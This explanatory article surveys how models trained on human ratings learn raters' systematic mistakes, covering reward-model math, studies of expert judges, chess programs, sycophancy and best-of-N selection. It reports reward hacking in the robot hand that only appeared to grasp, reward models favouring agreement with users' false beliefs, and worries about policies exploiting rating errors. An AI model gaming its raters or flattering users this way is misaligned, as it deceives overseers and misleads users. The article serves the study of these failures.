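# Human error as a learned target: why models trained on human judgments may copy human mistakes off distribution

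## What does it mean for a model to learn human mistakes?

Many AI systems learn from human judgment. Developers collect people's answers, scores or choices between outputs, then train a model to predict those judgments or to produce work that people judge favorably. Researchers call these people raters and each recorded judgment a label. Raters make mistakes, and the labels don't show which judgments are wrong, so a model that gets better at predicting raters can also get better at predicting their mistakes. AI safety researchers disagree about how much this happens and whether models repeat the mistakes in situations that no rater judged.

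An early example comes from 2017, when the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind tested a way of training simulated robots without writing the goal in code. A person watched two short video clips of a robot and picked the one that looked closer to the goal, and training then made the robot do more of what people picked. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

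The raters saw a flat picture from one viewpoint. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a later post on failures of this kind, points out that a person cannot tell from that viewpoint whether the hand has the ball or has merely moved in front of it. Training rewarded only the raters' approval, so contact between finger and ball mattered only if it changed what a rater saw. Hovering in front of a ball is presumably also easier to find by chance than a firm grip, and these robots began with random movements. This kind of failure does not require any intention to deceive. One speaker in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a published dialogue about AI risk, describes the general problem as adverse selection, in which training strengthens outputs that look good but are bad, and weeds out only the bad ones that raters catch. To fix the problem with the robot hand, OpenAI drew thick white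 lines into the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

### How a model learns from judgments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method in full but does not include the hand example. The method is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model's predictions fit the labels. If the labels are written answers, the model learns to give a high probability to the answer the rater wrote. If they are scores, it learns to predict the score, and if they are choices between two outputs, it learns to predict which one the rater will pick. Christiano and colleagues used choices because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. Their raters saw clips one to two seconds long, took three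 to five seconds on average to compare a pair, and could also call a tie or decline to compare. The instructions sensibly included the line "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip," so every label depended on what the clip appeared to show.

Asking a person about every movement of a robot would take far too long. The choices therefore go into a reward model, which learns to predict raters' preferences and then stands in for the raters. For each moment of a clip it puts out a number, the predicted reward. Write R(A) for the sum of these numbers over clip A, and R(B) for the sum over clip B. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

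P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If the two sums are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as A's lead grows. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert the gap between two players' ratings into the chance that one beats the other. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice.

Suppose that 100 raters compare a clip of a clumsy but real grasp with a clip of an empty hand hovering neatly in front of the ball, and 80 of them prefer the empty hand. A reward model that predicts this 80 per cent has an average loss of about 0.50. One that ranks the clips correctly, giving the empty hand only a 20 per cent chance of being preferred, has an average loss of about 1.33. Training therefore favours the mistaken ranking. The best fit gives the fake grasp about 1.39 more points of reward than the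 real one, and more labels from the same kind of rater would not correct this.

A separate model, the policy, chooses the robot's actions. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and training makes it more likely to repeat those that the reward model scores highly. The same method works on text. For *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI had people compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on their choices and used it to improve the system that wrote the summaries.

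Labels alone do not determine which rule a model learns. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a trainer who wants to rid a language model of superstitions. Asked what happens when you break a mirror, the model replies that nothing happens and that anyone who says otherwise is superstitious. The trainer marks this as right, and does the same when the model gives that reply about stepping on a crack. Telling the truth fits both labels, but so does giving that reply to every question, including one about sticking a fork in an electrical socket. Labeling the socket question would rule out always giving that reply, but many other rules would still fit. A learning method's tendency to settle on one rule rather than another when both fit the training data is called its inductive bias.

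A distribution is the range of inputs a model receives and how often each kind occurs. An input is off distribution if the training data contained few or no inputs like it. Christiano and colleagues had trouble with such inputs in the video game Pong when they trained a reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training. As the agent's play changed, the comparisons no longer covered it, and in some runs the agent learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which led to rallies that could go on forever.

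Reward models also make mistakes they didn't copy from people, on familiar inputs as well as unfamiliar ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied superficial features of text, such as length and jargon, and found that they correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and at −0.12 with those of people. So a reward model's bad judgment is evidence of copying only if people can be shown to make the same mistake.

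### Random and systematic error

A random error varies from rater to rater or from moment to moment. A teacher adding up the marks on a pile of exam papers will occasionally get a total a mark too high or a mark too low, and over the whole pile these errors roughly cancel.

A systematic error is a mistake people make predictably in a given kind of case. A speaker in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* illustrates this with a day at a theme park, where queues took up 95 per cent of the time but only about 30 per cent of the memory. If most visitors' memories lean the same way, a survey will understate the time spent queuing whether it asks ten visitors or a thousand.

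The fake grasp worked because of a systematic error, since anyone looking through that camera would tend to misjudge depth in the same way. Christiano and colleagues allowed only for random error. Their formula assumes a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random, which stops an occasional slip from counting as strong evidence. It cannot represent a rater who goes wrong whenever the hand is in front of the ball, because the assumed error rate is the same for every pair of clips and the assumed errors favour neither side. It makes the result in the invented example slightly worse, because it attributes some of the 20 dissenting votes to chance even though the dissenters were right. The fake grasp's lead grows from 1.39 to 1.61.

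*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper about errors that depend on the rater's condition, also distinguishes random from systematic noise. Neural networks often tolerate a lot of random label noise with only a moderate loss of performance, while systematic noise biases the result in one direction and standard training does not remove that bias. Using better raters should reduce careless errors, but it will do less about mistakes that careful people share. OpenAI, for example, hired a few contractors for its work on summaries instead of using an online crowd, to improve data quality.

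### Three separate claims

When people warn that AI systems will learn human mistakes, they may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The learning claim is that a model picks up raters' systematic errors on cases like those in its training data. This follows almost directly from the loss, as the example of the 80 raters shows, provided that the model can detect what triggers the error. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) supports both the claim and this condition. Reward models that learn directly from preference labels can reproduce undesirable tendencies in the judgments, such as a preference for sycophancy (telling people what they already believe or like to hear). A reward model that uses a written list of criteria has less capacity to learn a bias that depends on something the list omits.

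The persistence claim is that the model keeps making those errors off distribution. The training loss cannot establish this, because it measures fit only on the training data. Suppose a model has learned to reproduce raters' mistakes about grasping. It may have learned to predict what raters will approve, in which case it will repeat their mistakes in new scenes. Or it may have fit the same labels by learning what a grasp is, with a narrow exception for one camera position, in which case it will make the mistake only from that position.

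In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) compare a model that predicts the human answer with one that reports its own conclusions about the world. A single human mistake in the labels gives the first model a lower loss, because it "correctly copies the mistake". If the raters never err, the two models have the same loss, and they say it is not obvious which one training would find. Their argument makes it a serious possibility that human mistakes persist off distribution, but it does not show that this is the usual outcome, since a real model may also learn truth with exceptions.

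The stronger mechanism claim is that the model makes these errors by using a general model of people, an internal representation of what humans notice, believe and overlook that it also uses for many other purposes. An error can persist without such a representation. For example, a reward model might have learned only to give a high score to pictures in which the hand overlaps the ball. That rule would carry over to new objects and new rooms without any knowledge of people.

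Moving the camera to the side would distinguish the two explanations, because a person could then see the gap between hand and ball. A reward model with the overlap rule would still give a high score when the hand overlapped the ball in the image, whereas one that predicted people's judgments would give a low score. But the second model would also give high scores to illusions that never came up in training, if they would fool people. That makes it more worrying than the first if a powerful policy is searching for high scores.

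Several researchers who worry about persistence do not base that worry on this mechanism. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers the case where doing "what a human would do" is simpler than answering honestly, even for a system with no other need to predict people. Christiano and colleagues likewise treat reusing an existing model of people as a special case. They argue that a technique that blocked this reuse would probably still let a system simulate human reasoning from scratch.

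The robot hand is evidence only for the learning claim. In the standard procedure, raters kept judging new clips as the robot's behaviour changed, so the fake grasp probably stayed within the range of behaviour they had judged. There is also no reason to suspect that the hand's reward model contained a general model of people. The reward models that Christiano and colleagues used for simulated robots had two layers of 64 units each, and if the hand's was of similar size, it was too small to contain one.

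### Questions that people cannot check

Persistence matters most for systems that people consult on questions they cannot check. When people can check, they can fix a copied mistake by noticing that the hand is empty, adding the white lines and collecting better labels. But people also want to know whether a plan too complicated for them to follow will work as promised, or whether a vault still holds its diamond when the camera image may be false. Christiano and colleagues observe that such questions cannot be labeled reliably, because raters would often answer them wrongly. Their baseline is to train on easier questions, where people are confident, and hope that the model carries the right habit over to the hard ones, which are off distribution by design.

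A model that learned its raters' mistakes would give the same wrong answers as people, but with the authority of a more capable system, whereas a model that avoided those mistakes could help people correct them. Reviewers would be slow to notice the learned mistakes because the answers would match their own judgment. Errors that people wouldn't make are easier to catch because they are surprising.

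The harm from a learned error depends on its size as well as its persistence. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors" and that maximising their ratings would therefore be fatal. One speaker in the dialogue asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be a catastrophe. The other replies that being slightly wrong everywhere would be fine, but that optimising hard for ratings leads a system to the regions where human ratings are wildly wrong. The dialogue acknowledges that this argument assumes a system that optimises for the ratings. Whether training produces such a system is a further question.

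Researchers disagree about what models will do beyond the labels they were trained on. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* draws on seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers. It reports that a large share of the optimists expect to find a way to get sufficiently capable models to generalise as intended, by honestly reporting what they believe. The post's author had long avoided the simple version of that strategy, which is to train on the answers people are sure of, fearing that the model would learn to say whatever a human would say.

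## Which human mistakes survive training, and which average out?

Models trained only on human judgments are often more accurate than the people who made those judgments. This is possible because random errors partly cancel when a model learns from many judgments. Systematic errors limit how much accuracy the model can gain this way.

### Why the best prediction is the average label

Suppose raters score answers on a ten-point scale, and let t be the score an answer deserves. The label y that a rater gives it is

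y = t + b + e

where b is the systematic error raters make on answers of that kind and e is a random error that averages zero. A common way to train a model to predict scores is squared loss, which penalises a prediction f by (y − f)². To find the best f, write y − f as (t + b − f) + e and square it. Over all the raters who might have scored the answer, the cross term 2(t + b − f)e averages zero because e does, which leaves

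average loss = (t + b − f)² + variance of e

The model cannot change the variance of e, so it can only shrink the first term, which reaches zero when f equals t + b, the average label. Random error therefore adds the same amount to the loss of every prediction and doesn't favour any wrong one, while the model learns the systematic error b along with t.

Say that raters overrate confident answers by 0.8 points, and that their random error has a standard deviation of 1.5. If n raters score a confident answer independently, the mean squared error of their average is

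0.8² + 1.5²/n = 0.64 + 2.25/n

The error is 2.89 with one rating, 0.87 with ten and 0.66 with a hundred. More ratings can't bring it below 0.64, because averaging doesn't remove the overrating. The overrating accounts for 22 per cent of the error with one rating and 97 per cent with a hundred.

Developers rarely pay for a hundred ratings of the same answer, but a model can get much the same effect from single ratings of many similar answers if it can detect which answers are similar. Suppose raters score confident answers 0.8 points too high, and half of all answers are confident. A model that can't detect confidence would add 0.4 points to every score, which would leave the ranking correct. A model that detects confidence would give 5.8 to a confident answer worth 5.0 and 5.5 to a hesitant answer worth 5.5, so it would rank the worse answer higher.

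The calculation also assumes that the random errors are independent. If one harsh rater gives a hundred ratings, averaging them doesn't remove the harshness. A bias not shared by others therefore acts as a systematic error if one person labels everything, but mostly cancels out if hundreds of people share the work.

### Voting on right and wrong

Many labels are choices between two options, such as correct and incorrect. As with the fake grasp, the best prediction is the share of raters who choose each option. If 40 per cent of raters get an item wrong, a well-trained model gives the right label a probability of 60 per cent, so its most likely label is the right one. More data makes the majority label more reliable, since a majority of 11 such raters is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

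If 60 per cent of raters get an item wrong, a majority of 101 raters will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. More data then only increases the model's confidence in the wrong label.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can be the most common without being the majority answer. This happens easily if people make different mistakes. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with simulated experts who wrote short texts about a made-up world. Each expert knew only 20 per cent of the facts and had randomly chosen false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly. On any question, about 20 experts would agree on the true answer, while the other 80 would give differing wrong answers.

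This result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a language model picks its answers. At temperature 1, a model gives each answer with the probability it has assigned to that answer. Near temperature 0, it almost always gives the most likely one. At temperature 1, the model was only about as accurate as a single expert. It had learned the experts' mistakes along with their knowledge, and the low temperature kept most of the mistakes out of its answers.

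Non-experts often hold the same misconceptions, so their mistakes don't reliably average out. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still do better than its sources if people write more about what they know than about what they don't, as when lawyers post more about law than other people do. Internet text probably has this property to some degree. Raters who judge whatever a company sends them are less able to avoid subjects they don't understand, so a misconception that most of them share will determine the majority judgment.

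### Models of expert judges

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Each had rated 861 patients using their 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of the scores, to predict that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the patients' real diagnoses to fit the models.

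The psychologists' ratings correlated .28 on average with the diagnoses, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The models of the psychologists averaged .31, and 86 per cent of them beat the person they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the model still did better in 72 per cent of the comparisons. Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and distraction make a person rate the same profile differently on different occasions, and a formula leaves that variation out.

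The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings in Goldberg's study reached .35, and a model fitted to that average did slightly worse, at .33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the model could remove little more, and it lost some real skill that a weighted sum could not express. A simple formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others did much better, at .44, and the best possible weights gave .46.

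Most of that shortfall looks systematic. In Goldberg's analysis, the accuracy of a judge's model equals the accuracy of the best possible weights, .46, multiplied by the correlation between the judge's formula and the best one. That correlation was .68 for the typical psychologist and only .72 for all 29 combined. If each psychologist had misread the scores in a different way, combining their judgments should have raised the correlation much more. In a 1965 passage that Goldberg quotes, the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser predicted that a model of several judges would smooth out fluctuations and individual quirks but reproduce any misconceptions the judges shared.

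Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020), a guide to models trained on expert judgments, describes a study in which Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn. The experts largely agreed, and a model of a typical expert matched their ratings closely, but its predictions correlated only weakly with actual yield. The model's weights showed that the experts paid too much attention to ear length. Hughes did not report how accurate the experts were, so the study does not show whether the model was more accurate than they were.

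*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives a reason to doubt that the models of judges succeeded by extracting the judges' wisdom. Dawes and Corrigan compared the models with formulas that weighted every variable equally, and with formulas whose weights were random except for their signs, which were chosen in advance. The figures are average correlations with the true outcome.

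| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades (judges at Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' grades (judges at Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses in an experiment | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

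In all five cases, the models of the judges beat the judges, but equal weights beat the models. Much of the models' gain over the judges seems to come from applying any sensible formula consistently. On the faculty ratings, the weights copied from the admissions committee did worse than random ones. The committee apparently had mistaken ideas about what mattered, and the model reproduced them. The comparison is rough because the committee's figure of .19 rests on only 23 of the 111 students.

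These models were also too simple to copy much. A formula with 11 weights can reproduce a judge's habit of relying too heavily on one score, but not a mistake that depends on an unusual combination of scores. A modern neural network can learn both, so it may preserve more of a judge's skill and more of the judge's systematic error than Goldberg's formulas did.

### Two chess programs trained on human games

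Chess is useful for studying such errors because chess engines play far better than people and can measure how bad a move was. Two research groups trained neural networks to predict the next move in human games from Lichess, a free chess website. One group wanted a program that plays like a person, including the blunders, and the other wanted to test whether a program could outplay the people it learned from.

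*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes the first program, Maia, which consists of nine networks, each trained on 12 million games between players of similar strength. Lichess measures strength with a rating, which averages about 1500. Strong chess programs look several moves ahead, but Maia's developers left this out because it made Maia worse at predicting people's moves. Five of the networks, trained on ratings from 1100 to 1900, correctly predicted between 50.8 and 52.9 per cent of moves at the level they predicted best. Two much stronger programs, Leela and Stockfish, reached at most 46 and 41 per cent. Each Maia network was also most accurate for players close to the strength it had trained on, so it had learned how players at that level differ from stronger and weaker ones.

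All the programs predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones. But Maia predicted moves of almost every quality better than Leela did, including large blunders. Maia's prediction is the single move it rates most likely, so when it correctly predicts a blunder, it has ranked that blunder above every good move. Such a blunder is like an item that most raters get wrong. A later version, *Maia-2* (2024), assigned higher probabilities to the moves people played, and its advantage over the original was larger for errors and blunders than for the best moves. If blunders were pure chance, no model could get better at predicting them, so a good part of human blundering must be systematic.

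Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, built the second program, ChessFormer. They trained separate versions on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, using only the written record of each game and its result, without the board, rules or ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the versions limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data.

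Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000 version's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points in an average position, but by more than 5 points in some. This fits how weak players tend to lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious mistake at a bad moment. If different players make different mistakes, more of them choose the good move than any particular blunder, and a low temperature makes the model choose it too.

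Zhang and colleagues also prove that the low temperature is necessary in their setting. If every source is equally likely to have labeled any given input, a model that reproduces the distribution of their answers performs at the sources' average, so it cannot beat the best of them. Zhang and colleagues also require the sources' errors to be diverse. The version trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its sources, and it may show what happens when errors are not diverse. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that the same relationship does not hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. On this view, players rated 1500 share many misunderstandings, which voting cannot correct.

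The researchers found less variety in the moves of the group that included stronger players, but they could only measure it in positions that came up more than 100 times, which left out most of the middle of the game. The explanation is plausible, but less variety could also mean that these players agree on more of the good moves, and the experiment doesn't separate that from shared mistakes.

Maia and ChessFormer both learned human mistakes, even though Maia is known for blundering like a person and ChessFormer for outplaying the players it was trained on. At temperature 1, ChessFormer made the scattered mistakes of those players, and at low temperature it would still make any mistake that most of them made.

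### Changing the label

Collecting a different kind of label can sometimes remove a systematic error. Dawes describes a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated how severe the disease was. The severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to the doctors' recorded observations and the patients' survival times did predict survival. The doctors had noticed the right things but combined them badly, so a model trained on their severity ratings would have learned to combine them badly too.

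Researchers in the United States later applied the same idea to X-rays of arthritic knees. Radiologists grade the damage on a five-level scale developed decades ago from studies of white British patients. Among 4,172 patients who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, Black patients reported pain 10.6 points higher than other patients on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points. This seemed to suggest that most of the extra pain had causes outside the knee, such as stress.

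The researchers trained a neural network to predict a patient's own pain score from an X-ray, then tested it on 1,295 patients it had not seen. Comparing patients with the same predicted score narrowed the gap to 6.1 points. The network's score accounted for 43 per cent of the gap, compared with 9 per cent for the radiologists' grade. The X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the grade left out, and the network could learn them because patients' reports of pain reflected them.

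The study did not include a second network trained only on the radiologists' grades, which would have been the cleanest comparison. The study's network also learned to predict those grades and 18 other features the radiologists had recorded, a secondary task that helped it find medically relevant details. Still, a network trained only on grades would have learned to predict the average grade an X-ray receives, and that target would not have rewarded it for finding damage the scale ignores.

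Pain reports also contain errors, because patients differ in how they describe the same pain. If those differences correlated with something visible in an X-ray, the network would learn them too. Its score explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain, against 10 per cent for the grade, and the researchers could not say which features of the knee it was using. A network trained without any Black patients explained roughly half as much of the racial gap in pain as networks trained on equally large but more diverse groups.

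### Memorised mistakes

Everything so far assumes a model learns patterns that hold across many examples, but a large neural network can also memorise individual labels, including labels that are wrong by chance. If a tired rater gives an excellent answer 2 out of 10, a network trained on that example often enough may learn to predict 2 for it. This is also a copied human mistake, but it behaves differently from a systematic one.

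A memorised mistake depends on the details of a single example. The model repeats it when it sees that example or a very similar one, and deleting the example before training would prevent it. A learned systematic error depends on a feature that many examples share, such as a confident tone. The model will make the same error on answers it has never seen, and deleting any one example will make almost no difference. Stopping training earlier or adding more data usually reduces memorisation, but neither corrects a systematic error that the added labels also contain.

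In the earlier example of confident answers, suppose each answer in the training data has one rating. One model predicts the score each answer deserves, another predicts the average rating, and a third has memorised the rating each answer received. The table gives their mean squared error on confident answers against the training labels, new ratings of the same answers by similar raters, and the scores the answers deserve.

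| What the model predicts | Training labels | New ratings | Deserved scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deserved score | 2.89 | 2.89 | 0 |
| The average rating (0.8 too high) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.64 |
| The rating it memorised | 0 | 4.50 | 2.89 |

The memorising model scores perfectly in training but does worst on new ratings, because it repeats one rater's random error while the new rater makes a different one. Chess players' blunders are a real example. Most middlegame positions occur only once in ChessFormer's data, with one recorded move each. A program that only memorised those moves would have no move to copy in new positions, so ChessFormer must have combined what many players did in similar positions to play better than they did.

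Developers routinely test a model on held-out data, which catches memorisation. But if the same kind of rater labelled that data, the model that overrates confident answers will also have a lower test error (2.25) than the model that scores every answer correctly (2.89).

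## What mistakes have models trained on human ratings picked up?

Real reward models overrate confident answers, as the model in the invented example does. They also tend to overrate answers that agree with the user, and they can favour a certain length or format regardless of content. Some of these biases are easy to find in the human choices the models learned from. Others are much stronger in the models than in people, or are the opposite of what people prefer, so copying human mistakes can't explain all of them.

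### How a rater's habit becomes a reward

The formula that reward models use to predict choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It also works in reverse, giving the gap in reward that fits a given share of choices. If raters choose answer A over answer B a fraction p of the time, the best-fitting rewards satisfy

R(A) − R(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 65 per cent of the time. The longer answer then gets a reward advantage of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, which adds to any reward for quality. So if raters would choose the better of two equally long answers 65 per cent of the time, the better answer will only tie with a worse one that has this length advantage.

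*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports figures from 2,500 comparisons in a real dataset that several widely used reward models were trained on. When only one answer used a list format, people chose it 65.5 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.64. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time, a reward advantage of 0.18. These are raw counts, and some of the preference for lists may be deserved, since an answer with enough separate points to fill a list may also be more complete.

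### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tried to separate such influences in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected raters' choices with the others held fixed. The regression predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

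Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and a shift from 50 to 56 per cent corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.24. The raters also favoured truthful answers, so the two preferences conflict when a user is wrong.

To test whether a reward model scores agreement higher than correction, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They scored possible replies with the reward model used to train Anthropic's assistant Claude 2. That reward model had been trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. A convincing reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections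 that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the convincing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 per cent of the time.

The 95 per cent figure probably reflects more than a preference for agreement. The researchers had made the agreeing replies as persuasive as they could, by generating 4,096 for each misconception and keeping the one that another reward model scored highest, while the bare corrections offered no details. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, and people showed a similar weakness in it. The five crowd-workers who judged each pair, without internet access, tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

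These crowd-workers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so they had no reason to feel flattered. Some presumably shared the misconception, or couldn't tell which of two well-written replies was true. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) distinguish between raters liking a reply because it supports the user and liking it because it matches their own false belief. They conjecture, but did not test, that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, which would make ratings from a chatbot's own users riskier than ratings from independent workers.

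Agreement is sometimes appropriate, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) considered whether the user's claim was valid when it graded answers from three preference datasets. The answers people chose were somewhat more validating on average than the ones they rejected, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate. The human bias therefore looks smaller than a simple count of agreeable answers would suggest. A reward model that can't distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones may still learn from these examples to reward agreement, even when the user is wrong.

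Reward models also sometimes favour a user's mistake even when they would otherwise score the right answer highest. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a public leaderboard at the time. It kept only the questions on which a model gave its highest score to the right answer, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. The highest rate came from an older model based on the DeBERTa network, which favoured wrong suggestions 63 per cent of the time and right ones 60 per cent, so whether the user was right made almost no difference.

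For each prompt containing a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues had a language model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, which is often enough to matter for a chatbot that many people use.

### Biases that reward models add

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared people and reward models on the same answers to see which biases the models had copied from people and which they had added. For each of five features (length, list format, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to strengthen that feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared their majority choice with the scores of four reward models.

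For list format, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 per cent of pairs. People preferred lists in both the training data and the new comparisons, and the models favoured them too, so they appear to have learned this bias from people. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time.

The small preference for jargon in the training data suggests how this could happen. Experts use technical terms, so jargon may often accompany useful knowledge, and a model can get many predictions right by rewarding jargon. The rewritten answers add jargon without adding knowledge. People like this jargon less than the training data would suggest, but the reward model still scores it favorably. Part of the gap may come from different tastes, because the people who judged the rewrites had not labelled the training data. People may also notice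 a feature more easily when it is isolated.

In the sycophancy study, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the majority on about 41 per cent of individual pairs. They matched the overall rate without learning which flattering answers people would choose. When the study used three general-purpose chatbots as judges, they picked the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

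Fein and colleagues found that some models are biased toward long answers and others against them. For school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong solution with a short and a long version of a right one, which averaged 171 and 477 words. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the right solution was short, but usually scored it above the wrong one when it was long. Several newer models were more likely to reject a right solution if it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected, so the new bias should not be attributed to raters.

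To test the effect of confidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without this hedge than with it. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. An ideal rater would slightly lower the score of a right answer for hedging, but would raise the score of a wrong one.

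This experiment did not include human judges, so it can't show how much of the confidence bias came from people. The same is true of two other biases in the study. Moving the right answer to a different place in a list changed the models' accuracy by 2 to 28 per cent. Scores also correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. This last bias is hard to see as a human misjudgment, and a reward model might have picked it up from the mix of machine-written answers in its training data.

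### Choosing the highest-scoring output

A small bias in a reward model's scores can greatly affect what users see, because developers use the scores to select outputs. The simplest method is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one.

Suppose that quality varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model's error is independent of quality and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. An answer's score is the sum of the two, so scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12, if quality is normally distributed too. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning answer therefore scores about 2.80 above average. Quality accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in scores, so it accounts for 80 per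 cent of that gain:

gain in quality = 0.8 × 2.80 ≈ 2.24

gain in error = 0.2 × 2.80 ≈ 0.56

Selecting by perfect scores would have improved quality by 2.51, so these errors do only modest harm. The winner's score overstates its improvement by 25 per cent, but choosing it is still much better than choosing at random. As N increases, the winner's error and quality both grow, and the error stays at a quarter of the quality.

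This reassuring result depends on large errors being very rare. Extreme values are far more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a normal one. Suppose instead that one answer in 1,000 contains something that inflates its score enormously, and the rest are scored accurately. Suppose also that the inflation varies so much that quality barely affects which inflated answer scores highest. The table shows the average gain in quality from picking the highest-scoring answer.

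| Number of answers | Normal errors | Rare, enormous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.44 | 0.00 |

With 100 answers, the rare errors do slightly less harm than the normal ones, because usually none of the 100 has an inflated score. With 10,000 answers, at least one almost always does, and it gets selected even though it is no better than an average answer. A developer who tested only up to 100 answers would have no warning of this. Selection can still work if quality is heavy-tailed too, because some of the highest scores would then belong to exceptionally good answers. The outcome depends on whether the very highest scores come mostly from errors or from quality.

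Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for how best-of-N changes any trait of the outputs. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's mistake and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. Then

change in the rate of agreement = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of U^(N−1). For large N, this quantity is close to zero except for answers near the very top, so only the top matters. If a tenth of a model's answers agree with the mistake but half of its highest-scoring 1 per cent do, the best of 500 will agree about half the time.

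The average score can therefore be misleading. Suppose one reply corrects the user and ten agree. Raters choose each of nine agreeing replies over the correction 60 per cent of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that they choose it only 1 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing replies score 0.09 less than the correction on average because of the absurd one, but the other nine still have the highest scores.

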